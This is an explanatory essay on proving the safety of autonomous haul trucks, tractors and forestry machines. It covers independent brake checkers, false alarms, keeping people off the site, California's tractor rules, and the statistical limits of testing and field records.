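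Under this cautious position, the safety calculation may have to treat a learned detector that finds 99 out of 100 people as if it prevented almost no accidents, even though it clearly prevents many. The argument for caution is that nobody can predict which person the detector will miss, or whether its detection rate will hold in the next dust storm. A manufacturer can still install the detector as an extra layer of protection, but it shouldn't use the detector to justify a weaker brake controller or a more relaxed rule about walking on the haul road.

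European law is also becoming stricter. The EU's new machinery regulation, which takes effect in January 2027, treats autonomous machines with AI-based safety systems as high-risk and calls for official certification, according to Piovaccari and colleagues. They add that no internationally recognised certification process exists yet for farm robots.

### A simple checker

A manufacturer can use a learned component without trusting it by having a simpler, separate checker control the brakes. The learned component steers, plans and proposes a speed. The checker measures the distance to the nearest solid object in the truck's path, calculates the stopping distance with the formula above, and brakes if there isn't enough room.

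The checker doesn't have to identify the object. If the learned part misclassifies the crouching mechanic as a rock, the truck still stops, because the checker stops it for rocks too. Engineers can write the checker as conventional code, test it thoroughly and give it a performance level. But it has to be independent of the learned part. If both use the same lidar and dust covers the lens, neither will detect the mechanic.

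Researchers at Tampere University in Finland have studied a more ambitious version, which they call a safety reasoning module. In an ordinary safety function, de Koning explains, a fixed trigger produces a fixed response. For example, a machine stops when someone breaks a light beam. The module would assess the danger from sensor data as the machine works and select which safety functions to use.

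de Koning, Minav and Ghabcheloo (2025), in *Technical design requirements of a safety reasoning module for run-time risk reduction*, examined the idea on a tree harvester. This machine fells trees, strips the branches and cuts the trunks to length. The study concerned the step in which the machine feeds a log through for inspection. At present, a supervisor has to be in the cab for this, close to the danger if something goes wrong. According to Tampere University's *Conceptual safety system could protect humans when working with automated machines* (2025), the module would stop the process within half a second of detecting danger. A log moving at, say, 4 metres per second would travel 2 metres in that time.

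The study found that current hardware and software limit what the module could achieve, and that the necessary risk reduction may not be feasible in this case. Nobody has built the module yet. The case is difficult because a person is near a fast process and there is hardly any time to intervene, so the result doesn't rule out checkers for slower jobs or machines with more space around them.

The harvester study also shows how easily a checker can stop being simple. De Koning allows the checker to use either fixed rules or AI. Engineers can verify fixed rules in the usual way, but a checker that relies on them may handle complicated situations poorly. AI may handle those situations better, but the manufacturer then faces the original problem of showing that the AI is reliable.

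A narrower kind of checker monitors the learned detector's input. *ICRA 2025*, from MIRMI, the Technical University of Munich's robotics institute, describes a system for farm machines that recognises in real time when camera images are too poor to be safe, so that the machine can respond. This should help with dust, glare and darkness, but it won't help when the image is sharp and the network fails to recognise the person in it.

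### The cost of false alarms

A checker that stops for anything solid will stop for many things that don't matter. *Sensitive Device for Probing and Recognition of Obstacles in a Natural Environment* (Becher, Al-Bassit and colleagues, 2023) notes that lidar alone can mistake tall grass for an obstacle, even when the machine could safely drive through it. The paper's solution is a device that probes the obstacle, which is reasonable for a slow field robot but not for a loaded haul truck.

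Suppose each truck in the example fleet makes one needless stop per running hour and loses two minutes each time. The fleet would make 300,000 needless stops a year and lose 10,000 truck-hours, about 3% of its output, which is the work of between one and two trucks. With 300 real encounters a year, there would be 1,000 false alarms for every real one. Anyone who has to clear these stops from a control room will soon expect the next one to be false.

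At that point, the mine has a strong incentive to make the system less sensitive or switch it off. ISO seems to have anticipated this for farm machines, since the second part of ISO 18497 requires manufacturers to prevent users from adjusting obstacle protection beyond set limits. But these limits don't make the stops less annoying, so a frustrated operator may still look for another way around them.

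False alarms can themselves be dangerous. Hard braking on a wet road can lock a truck's wheels and make it skid, and a vehicle behind it may not stop in time. Some of the incidents discussed later involve skids. To reduce this danger, the machine can slow down or sound an alarm when a person or object enters an outer warning zone, and stop only when that person or object enters the hazard zone. But the sensors must then detect things farther away.

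Engineers can also make the software wait for several consecutive detections before it brakes, or filter out returns that look like rain. At 40 km/h, waiting an extra half second adds almost 6 metres to the 42 that the truck already needs to stop. A filter that removes rain may also remove part of a person, which is one reason Meltebrink and colleagues test the same sensor with different filters and reaction times.

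It is safer to let the learned detector only add caution, for example by slowing the truck early when it recognises a person far ahead, than to let it overrule the checker. Letting the truck drive on whenever the learned detector recognises grass would eliminate many needless stops, but safety would again depend on that detector, and the truck could kill the mechanic if the detector mistook them for grass even once. With the safer arrangement, the manufacturer has to accept most of the checker's false alarms or reduce them by other means, such as clearing vegetation from the roadside and keeping people and loose objects off the road.

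## Limiting where the machine works and who may be near it

Keeping people off the road also reduces the danger directly. A truck doesn't have to detect someone who never comes near it, so an imperfect detector may be good enough on a site that keeps people away.

Suppose the mine in the example closes off its haul roads, which cuts encounters from 300 a year to 3. A detector that misses 1% of people would then miss someone about once in 33 years instead of three times a year. The miss rate needed to make misses as rare as the hardware faults that coincide with an encounter (0.003 a year) would be 1 person in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

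That calculation is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that people who get past the barriers are as easy to detect as everyone else. A mechanic who took a forgotten track to reach a broken pump, for example, is more likely than most people to be crouching behind something and therefore harder to detect.

How far a site can keep people away varies a great deal:

| Setting | Who can enter | Who enforces the limit | What happens when someone breaches it |
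|---|---|---|---|
| Underground mine | Trained staff, through a few tunnels | Barriers linked to the control system | Every machine in the zone stops |
| Open pit | Trained staff and escorted visitors | Gates, site rules and a control room | Trucks avoid vehicles that report their position, but must detect anyone else |
| Farm | Family, workers, visitors, sometimes the public | The farmer, if anyone | The tractor must detect the person |
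| Forest | Almost anyone | Usually nobody | The machine must detect the person |

### Mines

*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) recommends separating autonomous machines from those with drivers where possible. The state's Department of Mines and Petroleum prepared this code of practice with mine operators and manufacturers before the first edition of ISO 17757 came out. A mine may use another method that is at least as safe, but a court may treat the code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard and of what was reasonably practicable.

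Much of the separation depends on how the mine is laid out. The department tells mine planners to consider separate roads for light vehicles, and where to put workshops, fuel stations, lunch rooms and the bores that drain the pit. A different layout might have kept the mechanic's pump away from a haul road.

In an underground mine, rock surrounds a loader's working area, so people can reach it only through a few tunnels. The mine can put a gate or a light beam across each one. When someone opens the gate or breaks the beam, the system stops every machine inside. No machine should restart until a person has checked that no one is inside and reset the barrier.

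The barrier has to be far enough from the machines for them to stop in time. A loader at 20 km/h, with the same reaction time and braking as the truck in the earlier example, would take just under 4 seconds and 13 metres to stop. Someone walking towards it would cover another 5 metres in that time, so the barrier should be at least 19 metres from the nearest point the loader can reach.

Such a barrier reacts the same way to a person, a pickup or a dog without having to recognise which it is, and engineers can work out its performance level by the ordinary method. However, one person carelessly stepping across it stops production in the whole zone.

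An open pit is too big and busy for this. Graders, water carts and pickups with drivers use the same roads as the autonomous trucks, so mines usually have every vehicle broadcast its position by radio. The control system then makes a truck slow down or stop if its path would bring it too close to another vehicle. A *geofence*, a virtual boundary that software compares with each truck's position, keeps the trucks inside their zone. At the entrances, the mine admits drivers who have a permit and a vehicle with working equipment. Everyone else needs an escort.

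This protects the mechanic as long as he stays in his pickup. If he walks 40 metres round the bend to the pump without a transmitter of his own, the control system has the pickup's position but not his, and he depends on the truck's sensors again. A visitor who slipped in behind another vehicle also depends on them. The NSW Resources Regulator tells mines to consider pedestrians "whether authorised to be in a work area or not", as well as people in vehicles and on structures such as conveyors.

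Position reports also depend on the radio network. A truck at 40 km/h travels 11 metres in one second without an update. The Western Australian department expects autonomous operation to be at least as safe as conventional operation could reasonably be, even after a loss of communications. In practice, a truck that no longer receives the pickups' positions has to stop.

Exits need controls too, because a machine that restarts too early may hit someone who is still inside the zone. The NSW regulator therefore lists exit controls with entry controls and procedures for approaching a machine and isolating it so that it can't move. It tells mines to identify their *critical controls*, those whose failure would greatly raise the risk even if every other control worked, and to check routinely that they are effective. A gate into an autonomous zone would often be a critical control.

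The rules are hardest to follow in an emergency, because rescuers are in a hurry and may never have worked in the zone. Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum wants procedures for shutting the machines down and isolating all or part of the area. A member of the autonomous mining team should brief the rescuers and may have to escort them.

Under the code, the manufacturer and any other system builders tell the mine about the residual risk and how the system performs, including how it responds. The mine includes this information in its safety plan, trains everyone on site and checks that its own radios, servers and positioning equipment meet the builder's requirements. An existing mine that wants to introduce autonomous machines must submit an addendum to its project management plan describing the zone, the system's limitations and the tasks people will do inside the zone. This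 lets the regulator question the arrangement before the machines start work.

Mines have to manage traffic even when every truck has a driver. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, updated in August 2026, covers traffic plans and the design and upkeep of haul roads. An autonomous zone extends the traffic system that the mine already has staff to run.

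### Farms

Few farms have anything comparable. A farmer who works alone may also have to drive the other tractor, deal with deliveries and look after the children. Field edges are often open, and a neighbour may walk across to look for the farmer. In England, a public footpath may cross the field, and the farmer can't close it for the afternoon. None of these people has had safety training, and a child may come closer because the tractor has no driver.

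Manufacturers can't control who enters the field, but they can restrict what the machine does there. A John Deere manager told AgriNews that the company's kit is for corn and soybean fields in the American Midwest. John Deere lists four series of tractors and six types of tillage tool that come with the necessary components. Whatever the company's commercial reasons, tillage is a sensible first task because farmers do it when there is no standing crop, so there is little to block the view of a person and little reason for anyone to be in the field.

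The mapped field boundary also limits where the tractor can work. According to *How to Fulfill Autonomy Boundary Requirements*, a guide from the John Deere dealer Koenig Equipment, the tractor won't run autonomously if the boundary fails the quality rules. The dealer compares the boundary to a fence line. It keeps the tractor from driving into the road but doesn't stop a child from walking into the field.

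John Deere relies on cameras and a neural network for that. *Autonomy will bring flexibility and productivity to farming*, in the company's magazine The Furrow, describes 16 cameras that cover the area up to 75 feet (23 metres) around the tractor and its tool. Future Farming's *John Deere's 9RX series* gives the top speed as 14 mph, or the tool's rated speed if that is lower. Fourteen mph is 22.5 km/h, although the article converts it to 16.1 km/h.

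With the same reaction time and braking as the truck, a tractor at 22.5 km/h would stop in 16 metres, well inside the area the cameras cover. If wet ground halved the braking, it would need 26 metres, slightly beyond the cameras' range. At 16.1 km/h, it would need less than 15 metres even with the braking halved. A tool dragging through the soil should shorten all these distances, but the cameras also have to detect a person at the edge of their range, where detection is hardest.

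The farmer supervises from a phone, using live video to start, stop and watch the tractor. Remote supervision is useful when the machine gets stuck or stops for something harmless, but it can't replace automatic stopping, because a tractor at full speed would cover the 23 metres in less than 4 seconds. John Deere also advertises the system as a way to do other work or spend time with the family, so the farmer will often be looking elsewhere.

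Monarch Tractor, a much smaller American company, proposed stricter limits for its electric tractors in a petition quoted in California's *Proposed Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board*. For the first 500 hours or the first year, an operator would stay on the tractor. For another 500 hours, covering all four seasons, the tractor could run with no one aboard as long as an operator on site received an alert whenever it detected an obstacle. It would move to the next stage only if there had been no injuries, accidents or close calls.

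Monarch also proposed warning signs at every entrance, a system to keep the tractor within its working area, and emergency stop buttons on both sides and at the rear. The tractor would have to stop before anyone came within 7 feet (2.1 metres) of it, whatever tool it was pulling.

The stages resemble how a mine starts with a small zone and expands it, but they have weaknesses. A thousand hours is very little compared with a target of one dangerous failure in a million hours. A single close call would keep the tractor at its current stage, which gives people on the farm a reason not to report one. The 7-foot limit is measured from the tractor, so a wide tool could hit someone outside the limit.

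Some machines work where people can't easily be kept away, so their makers limit speed instead. Rice Farming describes a driverless orchard sprayer that moves at about 2 mph, with lidar and bumpers that stop it on contact. It also pauses when someone in a special vest comes within 30 feet (9 metres). The vest works like the transmitter in a mine pickup, so it doesn't protect anyone without one, such as a visiting child. At 2 mph, however, the sprayer would stop in about 1 metre, and most people could walk away from it.

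Two codes of practice are meant to give farmers some of what mines already have. Grain Producers Australia's *Code of Practice* (2021) acknowledges the Western Australian mining code, and the state's mining regulator supported the work. The tractor manufacturers AGCO, CNH, John Deere and Kubota contributed.

The British code, BS 8646, followed two years later. BSI's *Use of autonomous mobile machinery in agriculture and horticulture* (2023) presents it as guidance mainly for owners and operators, though manufacturers, importers and distributors may also use it. The code clarifies each party's responsibilities, then covers risk management, farm planning and design, training and maintenance. These topics closely match the chapters of the mining code.

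BS 8646 gives recommendations, so a farmer can buy a machine without reading the code. The code also has a commercial purpose. BSI, the British standards body, wants it to encourage wider use of autonomous machines, particularly on smaller farms, and BSI's *Supporting the adoption of autonomous farming machinery* mentions the government's hope of regaining export markets. That purpose doesn't make the advice bad, but smaller farms are the least likely to have anyone with the time to assess risks, redesign field entrances and keep training records, so a code alone can't give them the level of control a mine has.

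### California's rule on tractor operators

California is much stricter than either code. Since 1977, it has required self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operation of Agricultural Equipment* contains a narrow exception for machines that follow a furrow. Their operator may be off the machine, but must have a good view, stay within 10 feet of the controls and keep the speed to 2 mph.

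In November 2018, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM), a trade group, asked California to change its rules to allow driverless machines as long as farmers used them according to the manufacturer's instructions. This would in effect have let manufacturers write the limits themselves. The state's Division of Occupational Safety and Health, known as Cal/OSHA, visited two sites that used related technology and found too little data to establish a safety record. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, which sets the state's workplace safety rules, rejected the request in May 2019 in its *Amended Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board* (2019).

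Monarch followed with a petition in December 2021 that included its conditions in the proposed rule. Cal/OSHA again found the data too limited to conclude that the tractor was as safe as one with a driver. The board's staff partly disagreed and recommended a committee to discuss topics such as detection benchmarks, emergency stops and ways to keep the machine in its field. The petition failed by one vote in June 2022, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *Monarch Tractor's petition for updated autonomous tractor regulations denied*. Monarch did receive a temporary experimental variance, which let it depart from the rule while gathering data.

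This position was somewhat circular, because the board wanted evidence from driverless tractors before it would change a rule that kept most of them from running. But other states had no such rule, so manufacturers could have collected evidence there.

Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban* reports that Cal/OSHA dropped its opposition in August 2024 and that the board set up an advisory committee soon afterwards. Under Cal/OSHA's new reading of the rule, driverless tractors may work if no workers are in the zone of danger. This is the same principle as a mine's autonomous zone, but without the gates. The new reading helps a farmer tilling an empty field, but not one whose crew is picking fruit in the next row.

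The committee met three times in 2025 and found almost no data on injuries from autonomous tractors, in California or abroad. According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*, the main reason is that accident reports usually don't distinguish these tractors from ordinary ones. The lack of recorded injuries is therefore weak evidence that autonomous tractors are safe.

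Staff offered the board four options. It could allow only light, slow, low-powered machines near people. It could require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing, loosely following the state's rules for autonomous cars. It could have Cal/OSHA approve each machine before commercial use, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses. Or it could leave the rules alone and use existing variances.

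Farm groups objected that individual approvals would overwhelm Cal/OSHA. An investor warned that young companies, which raise money on 18-month timelines, couldn't survive a year or more without revenue. The objectors also argued that autonomous machines can protect workers, since a driverless tractor has no one aboard to be crushed in a rollover and an unmanned sprayer keeps people away from pesticides. A union representative wanted more information on incidents and near misses. John Shutske of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and other safety experts favoured several layers of protection, including recorders for near misses and a performance review of models that will work near people.

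The review for machines that work near people seems the best targeted of these ideas, because it requires proof of safety for machines that can't be made safe by keeping people out of the field. It would still need an agreed test, and the state has not chosen one.

On 20 November 2025, the board declined to vote on the committee's recommendation and sent it back in search of a faster solution, according to AEM's *California Advocacy* (2025). AEM, which had lobbied for that outcome, thought the car-style approach could have taken close to a decade. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board later scheduled what it called a first stakeholder meeting on autonomous farm equipment for 1 December 2026, according to its *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings*. The notice did not yet list the sections of the code that might change. The 1977 rule still applies, eight years after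 the first petition.

### Forests

A forest site is hard to keep clear of people. Sweden's right of public access lets people walk, ski and pick berries on most forest land, whoever owns it. A forestry company can put up signs and tape across the tracks, but people who come through the trees won't see them, and the company can't fence every stand it harvests.

The terrain adds to the danger, because trunks and hollows hide people, and brakes like those in the earlier example could barely slow a machine on a slope that drops 1 metre in 5. A forwarder usually moves at little more than walking pace, which shortens its stopping distance on gentler ground. But its crane swings heavy logs several metres to the side and can endanger someone even when the wheels are still, so the forwarder's safe state has to include a motionless crane.

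In the Swedish forwarder trials, the planned route limits where the machine goes, as a field boundary does for a tractor, but it doesn't limit who else can be there. Researchers can clear a trial site and post people around it, while a contractor who leaves the machine working overnight may not have that protection.

AGRARSENSE, a European research project on technology for farming and forestry, plans to add drones that look for people near the forwarder. The drones would move with the machine because there is no fixed perimeter to guard.

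However, a drone can only detect people and can't keep them out. Dense branches may hide a person from above as well as from the side, and strong wind may ground the drone. The forwarder would then have to stop, which loses the contractor working time whenever the weather is bad, or go back to relying on its own sensors. To let it continue, the manufacturer would have to show that the forwarder is safe enough without the drone, which is the problem the drone was supposed to solve.

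### Site control and the order of adoption

Mines have been able to buy autonomous trucks since 2008, and farmers have been able to buy John Deere's autonomous tillage kit since 2025, but autonomous forestry forwarders had apparently not gone beyond prototypes by late 2026. This progress follows how controlled the sites are, from most to least, as we would expect if manufacturers have to prove more about the machine itself when the operator controls less of the site.

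Economic incentives would produce much the same order. Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum calls automation a commercial decision and sees the clearest benefits in bulk mining, because of its scale and continuity. A haul truck in the example fleet runs 6,000 hours a year. If a tractor spends 400 hours a year on tillage, automating the truck replaces 15 times as many hours of driving. Remote mines also have to fly in and house their drivers, so each hour of driving probably costs more.

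The comparison within mining favours economics over site control as the explanation for where autonomous machines are adopted. Underground zones are the easiest to seal, but they have less than a quarter as many tele-remote and autonomous-ready machines as surface mines have autonomous trucks. The two counts come from different years and use different definitions, and they don't show what share of each fleet is autonomous. Even so, tight control of the site wasn't enough to put underground mines ahead.

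Farming provides more evidence that site control matters. California's fruit and vegetable growers have a strong financial reason to automate, because their fields and orchards need a lot of labour and workers are hard to find. John Deere nevertheless began with tillage in the Midwest, where the fields are large and usually empty. Other factors could also explain that choice. California's rule discouraged sales there, John Deere already had a range of tillage tools to sell, and wide, bare fields are easier for a machine to navigate.

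By contrast, Monarch offered "driver-optional" tractors to smaller farms before John Deere's kit was on sale. But Burks Tractor, an Idaho dealership that bought ten of them for nearly $800,000 starting in early 2024, has sued the company, alleging that the tractors failed to operate autonomously, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *Monarch Tractor releases statement following reports of shutting down*. Monarch later laid off staff and switched to licensing its technology. Caterpillar then bought the company, according to people familiar with the deal quoted in Transport Topics' *Caterpillar Buys Autonomous Electric Tractor Firm Monarch*. An early sale is therefore weak evidence that a machine could do the job without a driver.

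Parks and sports fields fit the theory less well because the public can walk in. The California Farm Bureau points out that equipment similar to the banned farm machines already runs there without a rider. As with the orchard sprayer, these machines can be acceptable if they are light and slow enough, because that limits the harm they can do even when the manufacturer can't control the site.

Manufacturers can't make haul trucks and large tractors safer by making them lighter and slower, because buyers want them for their weight and speed. How much the manufacturer has to prove about these machines probably depends on how well the site is controlled, and whether anyone will pay for the proof depends on the economics. A forwarder that works among walkers needs a very reliable detector, and the cost of proving it would be spread over far fewer machines than for a haul truck or a tractor.

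## How much testing and field experience counts as evidence

Proving a machine safe takes running time, among other things. If a manufacturer's trucks run for a million hours without an accident, they may be very safe, or they may be moderately dangerous and the manufacturer lucky. A short calculation shows how dangerous the trucks could plausibly be despite that record.

If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate λ, the chance of having none in *n* hours is e^(−λn). When λn equals 3, that chance is about 5%. After *n* clean hours, engineers can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above:

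λ = 3/n

A fleet with a higher rate could still have a clean record, but the chance of that is less than 1 in 20.

To show that the accident rate is below one per million hours, a manufacturer needs 3 million hours without an accident. The example fleet runs 300,000 truck-hours a year, so it would take ten years. A manufacturer with 1,000 such trucks would need six months. If one accident happens, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the example fleet needs almost 16 years.

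Even then, one accident per million hours is a poor record if the accident is a truck hitting a person, since the example mine would have one about every three years. Showing that such accidents happen there less than once a century would take 90 million hours without one. The example fleet would need 300 years to accumulate those hours, and the 1,000 trucks would need 15.

The same arithmetic applies to detection trials. If a truck detects a dummy in 3,000 independent passes without a miss, the miss rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. The example mine needed that rate after it closed off its haul roads. With open roads, it needed 1 in 100,000, which would take 300,000 passes to demonstrate. At five minutes a pass, 3,000 passes take 250 hours, and 300,000 take nearly three years of testing day and night.

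Field operation tests the detector only when someone is in the truck's path. On open roads, with one encounter per 1,000 hours, 3 million truck-hours include 3,000 encounters. On closed roads they include only 30, and even if the detector catches all 30, its miss rate could still be almost 1 in 10. The better a mine keeps people away, the weaker its clean record is as evidence that the detector works. A manufacturer would be making a serious mistake if it used such a record to justify selling the truck to a busier site.

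### Why testing can't settle the matter before release

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit by Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a prior belief and updates it as evidence comes in. Consider an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for some time without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only 50%. More generally, after *t₀* clean hours, the chance of another *t* clean hours is:

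t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 3 million hours without a failure, the chance of completing another million without one is 75%. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the total in Monarch's petition, the chance is about 0.1%. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who plans to test for only 1,000 hours, but wants to conclude that the chance of a million failure-free hours is even, must already be nearly that confident before testing begins.

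*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, mainly concerns very strict targets, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. In one example, a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

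A haul truck's target of one dangerous failure in a million hours is far less extreme and falls within the range that Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability. A large fleet can run enough hours to test it, but only after the first release. According to Caterpillar's *Building on a 40-Year Legacy of Development Expertise*, the company began a pilot at a customer's mine in 2011 and put its first eight autonomous 793F trucks to work in Western Australia in 2013. If each truck ran 6,000 hours a year, a first year without accidents would have ruled out only rates above one accident in 16,000 hours.

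Finding and fixing faults during testing improves the product, but each further improvement takes longer because common faults tend to show up first, leaving the rare ones. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini examined from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost 12-fold.

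The same paper cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A manufacturer with 1,000 trucks would encounter a given fault of this kind about once every seven years, and its software might contain many of them.

### When clean hours don't count in full

The 3/n rule assumes that the product and its surroundings stay the same, but a software update changes the product. A fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to regain high confidence except to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

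Under the strictest rule, every update resets the count of hours to zero. If the example fleet received an update every six months, each version would accumulate 150,000 hours, enough to rule out only rates above 20 per million hours. That rule is too strict for a change to the wording on a control-room screen, but not for a new person detector. The Global Mining Guidelines Group recommends analysing the impact of each upgrade before testing it, and monitoring the upgrade afterwards. That analysis could justify counting some of the hours from earlier versions.

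Detection trials provide less evidence when they resemble each other. Suppose testers make 30 passes in each of 100 combinations of posture, light and weather. If the combination alone determines whether the truck detects the dummy, the other 29 passes in each combination add no information, so the testers have 100 independent trials instead of 3,000, and the limit on the miss rate is about 3 in 100. That figure applies only if the 100 combinations are a fair sample of what the truck will encounter at work.

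Moving to a new site causes a similar problem, because reliability depends on the environment as well as the product. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no method for converting a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Caterpillar writes software for particular applications so its trucks can cope with axle-deep ruts in the Canadian oil sands or steep grades in deep pits. A manufacturer therefore can't simply add hours from a dry iron ore mine to hours from a frozen oil sands mine.

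These points apply to Caterpillar's field record, which may be the most impressive in the industry. The company reports that its more than 820 autonomous trucks have hauled over 11 billion tonnes with no reported injuries. Caterpillar's *Autonomous machines* gives the distance as more than 380 million kilometres. If the trucks averaged 20 km/h, that would be 19 million hours, and the 3/n rule would put the injury rate below about one in 6 million hours. At that rate, the example fleet would average at most one injury in about 21 years.

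Those hours cover several truck models, many sites and a long series of software versions, so the limit doesn't apply to any one product a mine might buy today. The limit also depends on whether customers report injuries and on what counts as an injury. In 2024, Caterpillar referred more narrowly to injuries "resulting from the mining trucks operating autonomously", which might not include a technician hurt while repairing a stopped truck.

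Other companies report experience mainly in tonnes. The Construction Index reports, for example, that the converted trucks at Roy Hill have moved more than 500 million tonnes. That figure is useful to investors, but nobody can convert it into hours without knowing the length of the trips, let alone into encounters with people.

### What manufacturers can use instead

A *proving ground*, a closed site for testing vehicles, lets testers stage rare encounters often. With a dummy, and one encounter every five minutes, they can run in 250 hours the 3,000 encounters that would take 3 million hours on open haul roads. But they can stage only the encounters they think of, and they may not think of a mechanic crouching behind a pump.

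Simulation is faster still and endangers nobody. An engineer can send a simulated truck round the same bend thousands of times overnight, varying the speed, the road surface and the position of the mechanic. But if the simulated dust scatters laser light differently from real dust, even a million successful runs may be very weak evidence that the real truck is safe. Littlewood and Strigini raise a similar objection to mathematical proofs of software, which apply to a description of the product and its environment rather than to the product in the real world.

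Simulation is therefore better at finding failures than at proving their absence. When the simulated truck hits someone, engineers can recreate the scene on the proving ground and see whether the real truck does the same. The comparison also helps them judge how far to trust the simulator.

*Supervised running* puts the machine to work under real conditions with a safety driver ready to take over. It exposes the machine to situations that nobody planned. But whenever the safety driver intervenes, engineers have to judge what would have happened otherwise, and a clean record reflects the performance of both the machine and the safety driver. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study funded by the US occupational safety institute NIOSH, lists inappropriate reliance on a safety driver among the known problems of mining automation.

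Near misses are more frequent than accidents, so a manufacturer can estimate their rate sooner. After 100 near misses, it knows the rate to within about 20%, whereas with no accidents it has only an upper limit on the accident rate. But near misses are hard to define. If a truck stops 5 metres from a pickup, the safety function has worked, but something has also gone wrong. Near misses help predict accidents only if the two tend to rise and fall together, which is uncertain when automation changes how accidents happen.

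A manufacturer can also use evidence from earlier products. Suppose the previous model ran for 2 million hours without a failure, and engineers count each of those hours as half an hour on the new model. The new model then needs 2 million failure-free hours of its own instead of 3 million. The result depends heavily on that fraction, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

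They are also sceptical of relying on a good development process. If a company's process has produced five successful products out of five, an observer with no other information should put the chance that the sixth succeeds at 6/7, or about 86%. In their analysis, combining a good process with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

These methods can justify a limited first release. They can't replace the field record, which has to show whether the earlier judgement was right.

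### Comparing autonomous and manual mines

The best-documented field comparison comes from Jimblebar, a BHP iron ore mine in Western Australia that switched to driverless trucks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that recorded truck incidents fell 91%, from 590 per million hours in the 2014 financial year to 51 in 2018.

In the underlying study, *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) identified 998 incident reports involving haul trucks at the mine. The fall from 590 to 51 is for manual and driverless trucks combined. When compared directly, manual trucks had 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks had 866, a difference of only 11%.

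The paper gives yearly rates of 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51, but an overall average of 921. An average can't be higher than every year it covers, so either at least one set of figures is wrong or the two sets use different hours. Most of the decline came in the final year, when the rate fell tenfold. That drop might reflect the completed switch to driverless trucks. It might also reflect a change in what staff recorded or in the method of counting hours.

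The numbers of incidents don't depend on those hours, and they are more informative:

| Recorded incidents | Manual trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 566 | 432 |
| Injury to a driver or technician | 136 | 3 |
| Contact with another machine | 135 | 33 |
| Failure to give way to another truck | 74 | 0 |
| Slide or departure from the lane | 20 | 190 |
| Detection of a possible collision path | not recorded as a type | 135 |

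Automation clearly prevented many injuries. Most driver injuries were to the back, neck or shoulders, often from rough roads or heavy loading, and these can't happen when the cab is empty. But trucks left their lanes far more often, for example when they slid on a wet road or stopped abruptly after losing their radio connection. A falling injury total can hide this increase, because a slide that could kill someone in a nearby pickup injures nobody when no one is around.

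How staff classify incidents also affects the measured improvement. Pascoe and colleagues found that staff had filed a significant portion of the driverless incidents under financial impact instead of safety. Pascoe and colleagues counted these incidents, but a company that searched only its safety category would have missed them and found a larger improvement.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that Rio Tinto compared its autonomous and manual surface mines and found about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck-hours at the autonomous sites, compared with 2.76 at the manual sites. They caution that most of the autonomous sites are in Australia, so other differences between the mines may have contributed. Roads, training and reporting habits could all differ.

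Those differences would have to be very large to explain a tenfold gap on their own. But at 0.27 per million hours, 300 trucks running as much as those in the example fleet would have one near miss about every two years, so the lower rate may be based on only a few events. Jimblebar's rate of 51 is about 190 times higher, a difference that must largely reflect what each company counted, so comparing the two companies' rates directly would be meaningless.

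The safety improvements BHP has published differ depending on what was measured. BHP (2019) reported that automation had cut heavy-vehicle safety incidents at Jimblebar by 80%. BHP's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) put the fall in significant truck events there at more than 90%. In 2022, BHP reported 75% fewer collision incidents than at its non-autonomous mines, a comparison between different sites rather than of the same site over time. According to QMEB's *Employer rolls out driverless trucks to eliminate fatalities*, a BHP executive later claimed that vehicle near misses that could have been fatal had fallen by 90% at Jimblebar and Newman.

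All four point the same way, and it would be surprising if driverless trucks had made no difference. But they come from a company that was spending heavily on automation, and they overlap too much to count as independent confirmations. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a University of Queensland white paper, describes the collision risk as "markedly lower" than with manual trucks, but its example is again Jimblebar, so it isn't independent confirmation either.

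More recent company figures don't separate autonomous from manual work, so they can't show whether driverless trucks improved safety. BHP (2025) reported no deaths at work in the 2025 financial year and a 63% fall over five years in the frequency of injuries with high potential for harm. Safe to Work reports that in the following half-year this frequency was 67% below its level in the first half of the 2020 financial year, and that BHP gave automation as one of several reasons. Safe to Work also reports that Rio Tinto's rate for all injuries was 0.37 in 2025, unchanged from 2024.

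Public records can't yet supply the missing evidence. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched almost 92,000 American mining injuries and near misses from 2010 to 2020 and found none that involved automated mining equipment. The 3/n rule can't be applied to this result without *n*, the number of hours such equipment ran.

### Is "safer than a human driver" enough?

Manufacturers could avoid some of the argument over absolute targets by promising that their machines are safer than human drivers. There is a good case for this. In Littlewood and Strigini's example of robotic surgery, even a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk where human surgeons often fail, and insisting on near-perfection would then lead to more deaths.

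In surgery, though, the patient both bears the robot's risk and receives the benefit, whereas in a mine the drivers benefit and the people still in the pit bear the risk.

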